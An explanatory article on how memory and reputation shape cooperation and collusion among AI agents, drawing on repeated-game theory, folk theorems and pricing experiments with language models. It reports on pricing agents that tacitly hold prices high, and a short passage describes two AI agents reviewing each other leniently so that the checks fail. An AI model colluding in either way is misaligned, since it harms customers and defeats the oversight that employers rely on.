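# How persistent memory in AI agents changes cooperation, reputation and collusion

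## Repeated interaction and what an AI agent remembers

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing actions with little human direction. Many current agents run on a large language model, a system trained to read and produce text. Such an agent makes each choice based on its instructions and a record of what has happened. Persistent memory is any record of past interactions that an agent can use in later ones. It has become an ordinary product feature. For example, the AI company Anthropic turns it on by default for individual users of its assistant Claude, according to the company's announcement *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

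When AI agents interact repeatedly, an agent that remembers how a partner behaved can reward good treatment and punish bad. A partner that expects this has a reason to behave well from the start. Economists have studied this effect in people and firms for decades as part of the theory of repeated games. The same rewards and punishments can sustain either useful cooperation or price fixing.

### Two agents that meet again

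Suppose two agents, working for different companies, regularly exchange data. Each can cooperate by cleaning its data before sending it, or defect by leaving the errors in. Cleaning lowers the sender's payoff by one unit and raises the receiver's by two. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of cooperation between language models, uses payoffs of 2 each if both agents cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 3. Defecting brings an agent one unit more whatever the other does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), so two self-interested agents that meet once both defect and get 1 each.

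The same problem arises when the two agents are rival sellers. In *Prisoners' Dilemma*, the economists Dixit and Nalebuff imagine Coca-Cola and Pepsi each choosing a high or a low price. If both choose the high price, each earns 10 million dollars a month. If only one chooses the low price, it earns 12 million and its rival earns 7 million. If both choose the low price, each earns 9 million. These payoffs rank in the same order as those in the clean data example. A high price corresponds to clean data because it lowers the profit of the seller who chooses it and raises the other's.

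### Strategies, equilibria and the weight of the future

The stage game is the single interaction that the players repeat, here one exchange of data or one month of pricing. A strategy in the repeated game assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history of play. "Always defect" needs no memory. Tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move, needs a record of one round. Grim trigger cooperates until someone defects, then defects in every later round.

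In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the single-round prisoner's dilemma. For repeated games, this requirement is too weak because it allows empty threats. A seller might threaten to price below cost forever if a rival undercuts it, and the rival might believe the threat and never undercut. Neither gains by changing its plan, but the seller would not want to carry out the threat if the rival did undercut it. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points the players would never reach by following those strategies.

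Whether a threat deters cheating also depends on how much the players care about later rounds. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round, so a payoff two rounds away counts δ² as much as one today. It can also stand for the probability that there is a next round, in which case a game with δ = 0.8 lasts five rounds on average. In Dixit and Nalebuff's example, one month of cheating gains 2 million dollars and each month of retaliation costs the cheater 1 million, so two months of retaliation cancel the gain for a company that does not discount. At a monthly δ of 0.8, the company values the loss from those two months at only 1.44 million (0.8 plus 0.64), so cheating is still profitable. The rival would have to keep its price low for four months to deter it. Folk theorems give general conditions under which such punishments can sustain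 cooperation.

### The pricing game and the collusion index

Experiments on collusion mostly use a richer version of the sellers' problem, price competition with differentiated products. Each seller's product differs a little from the others, so a seller that cuts its price draws many of its rivals' customers but not all of them. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a two-seller version to test learning algorithms, and later researchers put language models into the same market. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extends it to four sellers, each with a unit cost of 1. The share of customers who buy from seller i is

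q_i = e^((a − p_i)/μ) / (Σ_j e^((a − p_j)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ))

where p is price, a is product quality (2 for everyone), a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing (0), and μ measures how different the products are (0.25). The smaller μ is, the more readily customers switch.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive price, 1.33, is the Nash equilibrium of the stage game, so a seller whose rivals charge 1.33 does best to charge 1.33 too. At that price, each seller earns a profit of 0.0815. The joint-monopoly price, 2.05, is what a single owner of all four sellers would choose, and it raises profit per seller to 0.2011. The monopoly price is hard to hold because a seller that drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 raises its own profit to 0.34.

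| Result for one player | Prisoner's dilemma | Coca-Cola or Pepsi, $ million a month | Four-seller market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects alone | 3 | 12 | 0.34 |
| Everyone cooperates | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Everyone defects | 1 | 9 | 0.082 |
| Cooperates while another defects | 0 | 7 | 0.079 |

The match in the last column is close but not perfect. Sellers can choose any price, and when rivals charge 2.05, the most profitable response is a smaller cut, to about 1.60. This leaves the rivals slightly better off than they would be under full competition. The basic dilemma remains, because each seller gains by leaving the high price but all of them lose if they all do.

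To compare markets, researchers use the collusion index:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (joint-monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index Δ is 0 under competition and 1 when the sellers earn the full monopoly profit. An average profit of 0.14 per seller in Lee's market gives a Δ of about 0.49. Δ can also fall below 0 when sellers price below the competitive level, or so far above the monopoly level that customers leave.

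Δ measures the sellers' profit but doesn't show how they earned it. A single round in which one seller undercuts to 1.50 and three hold at 2.05 gives a Δ of about 0.53, even though the high price is breaking down. Averaging over many rounds solves this problem. A more serious problem is that sellers can also produce a high Δ simply because they have failed to find the best price. Calvano and colleagues stress that, to an economist, collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment that makes it worthwhile to keep prices up.

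### The forms an agent's memory takes

A language model does not remember earlier rounds by itself, so someone has to supply any information the agent needs about them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, describe calls to a model as "independent computations with no persistent memory between them".

The simplest method is to paste a transcript of past rounds into the context, the text that the model reads before it answers. The pricing agents of Fish and colleagues receive every seller's price and their own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies the history length, the number of past rounds an agent can see, from 0 to 80. A transcript is exact for the rounds it includes but contains nothing from earlier ones. The agent and its operator can read it. A rival has its own copy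 of the public moves but not of the private sales figures.

Agents can also write notes to themselves. Lee's sellers see a table of the last 20 rounds, but their only record of earlier rounds is a plan and an "insight" of at most 40 words each, which they rewrite every round. In commercial systems the notes can be files that outlast a session. In the documentation for its *Memory tool*, Anthropic warns the model that its context might be reset at any moment and that it would lose any progress it has not recorded. Notes contain an agent's conclusions but leave out most of the evidence for them. An agent can therefore keep acting on a line such as "this rival always answers a price cut" long after the rounds that prompted it have left the transcript, even if it was never true. The business that runs the agent stores these files and can inspect or change them, and in Anthropic's consumer product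 the user can too.

A searchable store holds far more than fits in a context. It may be a plain text file, a graph, or a vector database, which represents passages as lists of numbers so that software can find those with similar meaning. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), divides the way memory works into three operations. Formation selects what may be useful later. Evolution merges entries, resolves contradictions and discards what seems of little value. Retrieval fetches the entries relevant to the current task. Information can be lost at each step, and losses at retrieval are the easiest to overlook. A record of a partner's past betrayal may remain in the database but have no effect because the search did not return it. The operator decides who has access to the store, and several agents can share one.

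Ratings store memory outside the agent. For example, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard for public registries on the Ethereum blockchain. One registry gives each agent a lasting identifier and another collects feedback about it. According to Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the deployed version stores a score, two free-form tags and a mark if the reviewer has withdrawn the rating. Details of the job can go in a separate, optional file. The rating itself therefore records a verdict but few details of the job, and anyone can read it.

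Trained algorithms remember in yet another way. Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Calvano and colleagues tested, keeps a table with one number for each pair of situation and action, an estimate of the long-run profit from taking that action there. After each round it adjusts one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

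The learning rate α sets how fast new experience displaces old. The "situation" is the set of prices from the last few rounds, so the algorithm has a short explicit memory of events and a long implicit memory of what tended to follow them. The table doesn't store individual rounds or the reason for any value. Its owner can read the values, but working out the resulting strategy takes some analysis. A neural network requires much more analysis because its experience is spread over a vast number of weights. The weights of a language model usually stay fixed during a game. Fish and colleagues also note that the providers left the study's queries out of later training, so a model could not carry lessons from one run to another that way.

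### A private record and a public one

Transcripts, notes and private stores mostly support direct reciprocity, in which an agent treats a partner according to how that partner treated it. This works only if the same partner returns and the agent can recognise it. In indirect reciprocity, an agent treats a partner according to how that partner treated others. This requires reputation, meaning information about past conduct that reaches agents who did not witness it. The information must be linked to an identity that other agents can look up.

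A public record lets strangers deal with each other, but it raises problems that a private one does not. On a simple record, an agent that defected against a known cheat looks the same as a cheat. To tell them apart, an observer must also know who the agent's partner was and what that partner had done before. Unlike an agent's own transcript of what happened, a rating contains only what somebody chose to report, so it can be dishonest. Xiong and colleagues found that ERC-8004 ratings rarely rest on verifiable interactions, and that building up or wrecking a reputation costs a median of about five cents on Ethereum and less on the two other blockchains they studied. ERC-8004 identities are also transferable tokens, so a new owner can acquire a good record without earning it.

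### Cooperation and collusion

In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and the suspects "cooperate" by keeping silent. To the police this is collusion, so the label depends on whether one counts the interests of people outside the game. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and notes that collusion in general usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate or agree, and tacit if they keep prices high only because each expects the others to do the same.

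When the two agents exchange clean data, their joint payoff rises from 2 to 4 without necessarily making anyone else worse off. The sellers, however, gain at their customers' expense. In Lee's market, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price earns the four sellers a combined extra 0.48 per potential customer, while buyers lose 0.66 by the standard measure of consumer surplus for this kind of demand. Dixit and Nalebuff say that price collusion generally takes more from buyers than it gives to sellers.

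The third party can also be an employer. Suppose a company has two agents check each other's work, and each learns that if it reviews the other leniently, the other will do the same. They reciprocate just as honest traders do, but their cooperation defeats the purpose of the checks. Hammond and colleagues point out that several proposed methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system not cooperating with another. A memory that records only who did what to whom is not enough to tell harmful cooperation from honest trade, because it leaves out the customer and the employer.

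Researchers hold four views of how memory affects AI agents that interact with one another. One is that memory and reputation produce cooperation, because an agent does better by behaving well when its current or future partners will know how it behaved. Another is that memory produces collusion, because pricing agents that can detect and punish price cuts learn not to make them. Liu and colleagues argue that long memory often destroys cooperation between language models, after finding that longer histories reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game they tried. Finally, some researchers doubt that high prices require memory. In a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, which Calvano and colleagues discuss, short-sighted algorithms with no record of past actions restricted output even more than far-sighted ones that had it.

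## What repeated-game theory says memory makes possible

Suppose neither of the two agents exchanging data keeps any record of earlier rounds. What one does now can't affect the other's later choices, so defecting gains it one unit in every round without reducing its later payoffs. The only Nash equilibrium of the repeated game is therefore for both to defect every time.

Cooperation in equilibrium requires both agents to remember something. If A remembers and B does not, B can't punish A for defecting, so A does best to defect. B then does best to defect as well. The same reasoning applies to sellers. In Lee's four-seller market, the equilibrium price without memory is 1.33 in every round, however long the sellers compete.

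### How patient the agents must be

If both agents remember, each can play grim trigger. Let T be the payoff from defecting alone (the temptation), R the payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect (the punishment). An agent that always cooperates with a grim-trigger partner earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that defects now earns T once and P from then on, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

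δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is the gain from cheating for one round, and the denominator is that gain plus the payoff lost in each round of punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. The threat of punishment is also credible, because once both agents defect in every round, neither gains by cooperating alone.

For Lee's market, T must be the profit from the most profitable undercut, which lowers the seller's price to about 1.60. This cut raises the seller's share of potential customers from 19% to 59% and its profit to 0.355. Sellers can then sustain the monopoly price only if δ is at least 0.56. The table applies the formula to this and several other cases.

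| Case | Temptation T | Cooperation R | Punishment P | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Coca-Cola and Pepsi, $ million a month | 12 | 10 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Four sellers, monopoly price of 2.05 | 0.3551 | 0.2011 | 0.0815 | 0.56 |
| Four sellers, price of 1.60 | 0.1642 | 0.1428 | 0.0815 | 0.26 |
| Two sellers, monopoly price of 1.93 | 0.4117 | 0.3375 | 0.2229 | 0.39 |

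These thresholds are low. If δ is the probability of another round, a δ of 0.56 means the game lasts a little over two rounds on average. If δ instead reflects the time value of money, a seller that reprices daily and discounts profits by 10% a year has a δ of about 0.9997, so impatience alone will rarely stop it from colluding.

Collusion can also be partial. In the table, four sellers charging 1.60 get about half of the extra profit that full monopoly would bring, and they need a δ of only 0.26. Sellers that are too impatient to hold the monopoly price may still hold a lower price well above 1.33. Collusion is also easier with fewer sellers. With two instead of four, the δ needed to hold the monopoly price falls from 0.56 to 0.39, because a seller that undercuts has fewer rivals to take customers from.

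Meeting in several identical markets at once does not make it easier for firms to sustain collusion. Wolitzky (2022) describes this result, by Bernheim and Whinston, in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory. A firm that cheats may as well cheat in every market, and its rivals can then punish it in every market. Both the gain from cheating and the punishment grow in proportion to the number of markets, so the threshold stays the same.

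### The folk theorems

Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) generalised the argument behind grim trigger. In a game with no known end, where everyone sees all past actions, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than a Nash equilibrium of the stage game does. They do this by threatening to play that equilibrium forever after any deviation. These strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium.

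Rivals can often punish a cheat more severely than that. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it plays its best response. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, the same as the payoff from mutual defection. In Lee's market, however, it is far below the competitive profit of 0.0815, because if three sellers charge nothing, the fourth can earn at most about 0.0006.

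Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that such threats can be credible. In a two-player game, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs above their minmax levels in a subgame perfect equilibrium. After a deviation, each player limits the other to at most their minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original plan. If either player deviates during the punishment, the punishment starts again.

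With three or more players, the punishers need a reason to take part. Three sellers that charge nothing each lose about 0.33 per round, which is more than each would earn under monopoly. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by giving the punishers a slightly higher payoff once the punishment is over. This works only if the players can reward the punishers without rewarding the cheat equally. They can if the game satisfies full dimensionality, which means that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example of a game that fails this condition, three players always receive identical payoffs, and no subgame perfect equilibrium gives them an average below 1/4, although the minmax payoff is 0.

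The theorem assumes that players observe every past action and can use the whole history. For convenience, Fudenberg and Maskin also let them coordinate on a public random event, such as a lottery draw. Under these assumptions, a very wide range of outcomes is possible, including full cooperation and the monopoly price. Patient sellers can also end up earning less than they would under ordinary competition, because each expects even worse treatment if it departs from the plan.

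### How many rounds an agent needs to remember

Two agents can play grim trigger while remembering only the last round, if both see every move correctly, even though the strategy depends on whether anyone has ever defected. Each agent cooperates in the first round, and after that cooperates only if both cooperated in the last round. A single defection leads both to defect in the next round. They then remember that mutual defection and defect again, so the punishment continues after the original defection has dropped out of memory. The threshold is still 1/2. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) write the sellers' grim trigger in this form, in which each seller charges the collusive price if both did so last round, and the competitive price otherwise.

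A pricing agent that sees only the previous round's prices can therefore follow a strategy that sustains the monopoly price. The strategy does not require a 100-round transcript, though one may help the agent in other ways, such as estimating demand.

Some other patterns of cooperation are harder to sustain with limited memory. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011), in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem*, consider two players in a prisoner's dilemma who take turns being the one to cooperate while the other defects. With the payoffs used here, each would earn 0 and 3 in alternate rounds, an average of 1.5. Suppose they remember the last M rounds and plan to defect forever if they see any break in the pattern.

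The problem arises when the only break the players can see is in the oldest round they remember. Under the plan, both should defect. But they will forget that round by the next one, so if the player whose turn it is to cooperate does so, the record they remember will look correct again. That player would rather give up one round's payoff and return to taking turns, so the threat of permanent punishment isn't credible. With a larger M, the same problem arises when the break is in the new oldest round. Simple mutual cooperation avoids it because one player can't restore a clean record alone.

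Economists have found two ways around such problems. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009), in *Repeated games with one-memory*, proved that one round of memory is enough for the folk theorem if players can choose among finely graded actions, because small differences between actions can encode the earlier history. For example, a seller could in principle use the third decimal place of its price to record that a punishment is under way.

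In games with only a few actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma, remembering one round may not be enough. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2016), in *Bounded memory Folk Theorem*, showed that remembering some finite number of rounds is enough. Their players regularly play set sequences of moves that show which plan they are following. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), a study of learning algorithms, restates a version of this theorem in which sufficiently patient players with some finite memory can get as close as desired to the payoffs they want to sustain.

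Agents may have memories of different lengths. According to *Can I Afford to Remember Less Than You?* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Press and Dyson showed in 2012 that remembering more than one's opponent gives no strategic advantage if the opponent follows a fixed rule based on a limited number of past rounds. This result doesn't hold in every game between players with different recall. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall* describes work in which players with much longer memories coordinate their moves in ways that opponents with shorter memories can't detect, and can then push those opponents below their usual minmax payoffs.

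### What one mistake does

The analysis so far assumes that agents carry out their plans and observe each other perfectly, but real software sometimes fails. An agent might send uncleaned data because a tool crashed, or misread an entry in its own notes. Under grim trigger, one such mistake ends cooperation for good. If two agents each defect by accident in 1% of rounds, cooperation ends after about 50 rounds on average.

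The one-round rule is almost as fragile. The agents escape mutual defection only if both cooperate by mistake in the same round, which happens once in 10,000 rounds at an error rate of 1%. Tit for tat does better, but after one mistake the agents take turns defecting, each copying the other's last move. Another mistake can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players cooperate only half the time, however rare the errors are.

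Generous tit for tat always cooperates after the other agent cooperates. To deal with mistakes, it also cooperates with probability g after the other agent defects. The next table compares the four rules when both agents follow the same rule and each intended move goes wrong 1% of the time.

| Rule | Share of moves that are cooperative in the long run | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1% | 1.01 |
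| Cooperate only if both cooperated last round | 1.5% | 1.01 |
| Tit for tat | 50% | 1.50 |
| Generous tit for tat, g = 1/3 | 97% | 1.97 |

An agent can't be too generous, or its partner will exploit it. In the data exchange, cooperating costs an agent 1 now. It raises the probability that a generous partner cooperates in the next round from g to 1, and the partner's cooperation is worth 2. Leaving errors aside, cooperation therefore pays if 2δ(1 − g) ≥ 1, or

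g ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ)

An agent can forgive up to 37.5% of defections when δ is 0.8 but none when δ is 0.5, where the rule becomes ordinary tit for tat.

But if g is below this limit, each agent strictly prefers to cooperate with a generous partner even just after the partner has defected, so it would rather not carry out the punishment its rule requires. The agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting only when g is exactly at the limit. It then has no reason to depart from the rule, and generous tit for tat is a subgame perfect equilibrium. Below the limit, the strategy can still work well between agents whose designers have committed them to it, but self-interest alone does not explain why they would follow it.

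Agents can also forgive by punishing for a fixed number of rounds. Two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 0.62, and three rounds are enough if it is at least 0.54. Shorter punishments lose fewer rounds of cooperation after a mistake, but they deter only more patient agents.

It also matters whether both agents know that a mistake occurred. If a file arrived with errors, both can see why the receiver retaliates and when the punishment should end. If the receiver only misread its notes, the sender sees an unprovoked defection and may start a punishment of its own. Fixed-length punishments require both sides to count from the same event, so they are harder to run from private records than from a shared record.

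### Price wars when nobody cheats

Sellers face a similar problem if they can't see each other's prices. A seller that loses sales doesn't know whether a rival has secretly cut its price or customers are buying less. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in this position. The firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which depends on total output and random changes in demand. If the price falls below a certain level, all the firms compete for a fixed period and then resume colluding.

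In equilibrium, no firm cheats, so every price war follows from a random fall in demand. The firms know this, but they still have to fight the price war because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

In a simplified version, suppose two sellers have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above and a δ of 0.9. Bad sales occur in 10% of rounds when both keep to the high price and in 50% when one cheats. The shortest price war that deters cheating then lasts five rounds. Bad luck sets off a price war after ten rounds of collusion on average, so the sellers spend about a third of their time in price wars even though neither ever cheats. If cheating raised the chance of bad sales only from 10% to 20%, no price war would be long enough to deter it, however patient the sellers were. A longer war would make cheating less attractive, but bad luck would often trigger it too, making collusion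 less valuable.

Better information about rivals' prices thus helps a cartel by making cheating easier to detect and by reducing the number of price wars that start when no one has cheated. Keppo and colleagues reach a related conclusion in their model of two sellers with unequal access to market data. Because the seller with poorer data can't reliably detect a price cut, it can't credibly threaten to punish one, and collusion then requires more patience.

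Noise can also make the length of memory important. Barlo and colleagues report a result by Cole and Kocherlakota for prisoner's dilemmas in which players see only a noisy public signal of each other's actions. The result concerns equilibria in which both players always have the same prospects. In some cases, permanent defection is the only such equilibrium with any finite memory, however patient the players are, while unlimited memory allows others. Hörner and Olszewski proved a folk theorem with finite memory under noise, but they needed a richer set of signals, and the memory required depends on the discount factor.

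Wolitzky explains that one signal for the whole market, such as a common price, contains too little information to discipline a large group of sellers. Each seller affects the signal so little that it may as well ignore the consequences of its own behaviour. If a platform publishes every seller's price separately, the amount of information grows with the number of sellers and this obstacle disappears.

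### Cooperation among strangers

In an open marketplace, an agent may rarely meet the same partner twice. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) and Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) showed that cooperation is possible even if agents can't recognise each other and see only what happens in their own matches. Each agent cooperates until a partner defects against it, after which it defects against everyone. Its later partners do the same, so defection spreads through the community and eventually reaches the agent that started it.

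The threat of spreading defection works more slowly than direct retaliation. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so defection takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone in a community of 1,000 agents. Still, the patience needed to sustain cooperation rises only slowly as the community grows, because early defections spread exponentially.

An agent that has been cheated may be reluctant to defect in response, because defecting speeds up a collapse of cooperation that will later hurt it. It may prefer to keep cooperating if it believes that few others have been affected so far. Ellison's solution is to make the punishment milder, for example with a public random signal that occasionally restarts cooperation. The punishment can be just severe enough that an agent is indifferent about being the first to defect. An agent that has already seen a defection expects to meet more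 defectors, which makes cooperating less attractive, so it is willing to defect too. Ellison also showed that this arrangement survives small amounts of noise and remains nearly efficient.

Cooperation in large anonymous communities does not survive a few agents that always defect. Wolitzky describes a theorem he proved with Sugaya in which each agent has some small, independent chance of being a permanent defector. In a sufficiently large community, average payoffs are then close to those of mutual defection in every Nash equilibrium, no matter how patient the other agents are. Nobody knows exactly how many permanent defectors there are, so one more is barely noticeable, and an ordinary agent can behave like one without much effect on how others treat it. This is a serious problem for marketplaces of AI agents, since some agents are likely to be faulty or hostile.

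Recognising partners helps if the same pairs meet often, because each pair can then run its own grim trigger. When pairs meet rarely, Sugaya and Wolitzky found that cooperation collapses again. Each agent observes only one partner per round, so in a community of N agents it takes on the order of N rounds to learn how everyone behaves, and any reward or punishment then comes too late to matter.

Sugaya and Wolitzky show that patient agents can cooperate again if partners can tell each other what they know about every other agent's standing. Kandori proved a folk theorem for communities in which each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that the community updates systematically. Biologists have studied particular labels under the names of image scoring and social norms. The theory therefore supports cooperation based on shared records more strongly than cooperation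 based on each agent's private experience.

Labels are less effective if agents can easily replace their identities. An agent with a bad record can start again as a newcomer, so the community can't treat it worse than a newcomer. Wolitzky reports that Friedman and Resnick showed that this limits what a community can achieve when agents sometimes make mistakes, even if the agents are very patient. The community can come close to that limit by making newcomers "pay their dues". New agents always cooperate, while established ones sometimes defect against them, which discourages agents from cheating and returning under another name.

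### Known endings and too many equilibria

All of these results require that the agents don't know which round will be the last. Suppose the two agents exchanging data know they will do so exactly 20 times. In round 20, both defect because no later round remains in which either could be punished. What they do in round 19 can't change this, so both defect then as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for both to defect every time, even if they remember all the previous rounds. Experimenters therefore hide the ending or make it random. Tewolde and colleagues use the equivalent of a biased coin flip after each round to decide whether another follows, and Lee tells the pricing agents that the game lasts an unknown number of rounds.

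Uncertainty about the partner can sustain cooperation, just as uncertainty about when the game ends can. Fudenberg and Maskin consider long games with a known last round in which each player has a small chance of being "crazy", meaning that it follows grim trigger even when this is against its interests. A self-interested player then has reason to cooperate, both to keep a crazy partner cooperating and to keep its partner believing that it might be crazy itself. If the chance is 1% in the prisoner's dilemma used here, their argument gives an equilibrium in which both players cooperate until about 300 rounds before the end. Other kinds of craziness support other outcomes, so this explanation does not predict a single outcome either.

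Permanent defection is always an equilibrium, even when the game has no known end. As *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) notes, playing the stage-game equilibrium in every round regardless of the past is subgame perfect. If an agent's partner will defect no matter what, the agent has no reason to cooperate, however good its memory is and however much it cares about the future. In Fudenberg and Maskin's prisoner's dilemma, which also has a threshold of 1/2, permanent defection is the only equilibrium below that value. At 1/2, it is still an equilibrium, along with many others.

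The agents therefore have a coordination problem as well as an incentive problem. Four patient sellers in Lee's market could sustain any price from 1.60 to 2.05, and each has to guess which one the others have in mind. If they are not allowed to communicate, they have to find a common price by trial and error, by following a leader or by settling on an obvious number. Folk theorems assume that the players have already solved this problem. Wolitzky points out that it might be harder in large groups, and says he knows of no work on this question for repeated games.

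The theorems also do not describe how agents learn. They show that once the players are in a particular equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. A Q-learning algorithm starts with no strategy and has to discover the value of cooperation by trial and error, while a language model starts with tendencies acquired in training. Either may fail to reach an equilibrium, even if its behaviour settles into a stable pattern.

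At least for people, the theory correctly predicts that the prospect of further rounds reduces opportunistic behaviour. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had volunteers play prisoner's dilemmas in which a random rule decided after each round whether to continue, and compared them with games of fixed length. The reduction was significant and closely followed the theoretical predictions.

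## The view that memory and reputation let agents cooperate

Even very simple software can cooperate through reciprocity. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit for tat had the highest total score, although it can never outscore the partner it is playing. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries, even though the entrants knew it had won the first. It did well because it and the programs that cooperated with it both earned high scores, while programs that tried to exploit it gained an advantage for one round and then lost its cooperation.

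Direct reciprocity of this kind doesn't help an agent that buys data from a different supplier every day. People do cooperate in such situations. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (2015) cites many experiments in which people help those who have helped others, and notes that internet commerce depends largely on reputation systems. If AI agents respond to incentives in the same way, they should also cooperate with strangers, as long as each agent's record reaches its next partner.

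### Helping a stranger

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. One player, the donor, can give up an amount c so that another player, the recipient, gains a larger amount b. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything. The exchange of clean data is two donation games played at once, with c = 1 and b = 2.

*Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) showed how natural selection could favour helping in this game even if the same two players never meet again. Each player has an image score that rises when it helps and falls when it refuses. Donors help recipients with good scores, so a player that helps one stranger is later helped by another.

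This requires enough players to know the scores. Suppose that a score reflects only a player's last move, that the next partner knows it with probability q, and that partners help anyone whose record they don't know. Refusing saves a player c now but costs it b in the next round with probability q. Helping therefore pays if

δqb ≥ c

In the data exchange with δ = 0.8, q must be at least 62.5%. This matches the limit for generous tit for tat, where a partner could forgive at most 37.5% of defections, because a defection that nobody hears about has the same effect as one that the partner forgives.

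### When a fair refusal looks like cheating

Image scoring lowers a player's score for refusing to help, no matter who the recipient was. Suppose B refuses to help a player in good standing, and A then meets B. A follows the rule and refuses B, which lowers A's own score. When C meets A, C sees only that A refused someone, so C refuses A and loses its own good score.

A single mistake can spread in this way. Suppose everyone uses image scoring with perfect knowledge of the last move, and 1% of intended help fails by accident. The share of players in good standing then falls by 1% per round, halving after 69 rounds and eventually reaching zero. If 1% of intended refusals also result in help by accident, cooperation settles at 50%, as it does between two tit-for-tat players. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) describes theoretical studies that also concluded that image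 scoring can't keep cooperation stable once such errors occur.

Self-interest undermines cooperation even when players make no mistakes. Because a player's score ignores the recipient's reputation, a player that gains by helping a good recipient gains just as much by helping a bad one. Players therefore have no incentive to punish bad recipients by refusing to help them, and without that punishment there is no reason to help.

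To solve this, a community can judge each move by the recipient's standing as well as by the move itself. To find the best way to do so, Ohtsuki and Iwasa considered rules that label each player good or bad based on the donor's previous label, the recipient's label and the donor's move. Pairing every such rule with every way of acting on the labels gives 4,096 combinations. Only eight, now known as the "leading eight", kept cooperation both high and stable despite errors. The table shows how they judge a donor.

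| Donor's label before | Recipient's label | New label if the donor helps | New label if the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Norms differ | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Norms differ | Norms differ |

All eight norms agree on five cases. Refusing a good player makes the donor bad, and a bad donor can recover by helping a good player. Most importantly, a good donor that refuses a bad recipient stays good, so punishing no longer harms the punisher's reputation. Each of the other three cases can be judged good or bad, and the eight possible combinations are the eight norms.

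The improvement is large. If refusing to help a recipient in bad standing always leaves the donor in good standing, and 1% of intended help fails as before, about 99% of players are in good standing in the long run and donors help in 98% of meetings.

### Private opinions

The leading eight norms depend on everyone agreeing about who is good. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) explains that in Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model, a central authority assigns each label and the whole population adopts it. Agents that keep their own notes have no central authority to make their labels match.

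Suppose agent A misreads a log and concludes that B refused to help. A now thinks B is bad, while everyone else thinks B is good. A refuses B to punish it, but the others see A refuse a good player and label A bad. D then refuses A. The others approve, but A still considers itself good, so it concludes that D is bad. One misreading has now caused disagreements about B, A and D, and each can lead to more.

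In 2018, Hilbe and colleagues used simulations to show that the leading eight norms often fail to sustain cooperation when opinions are private and observations are noisy or incomplete. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017) had also found, in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, that private judgement makes cooperation unstable and stops some norms that work with public judgement from working. However, they found that players that judge others could coexist stably with players that help everyone.

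Some norms recover from a disagreement faster than others. According to *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021), this depends mainly on how the norm judges a good player that helps a bad one, which is one of the cases on which the leading eight differ. If the norm approves of such help, an agent that wrongly thinks B is bad does not also turn against everyone who helps B.

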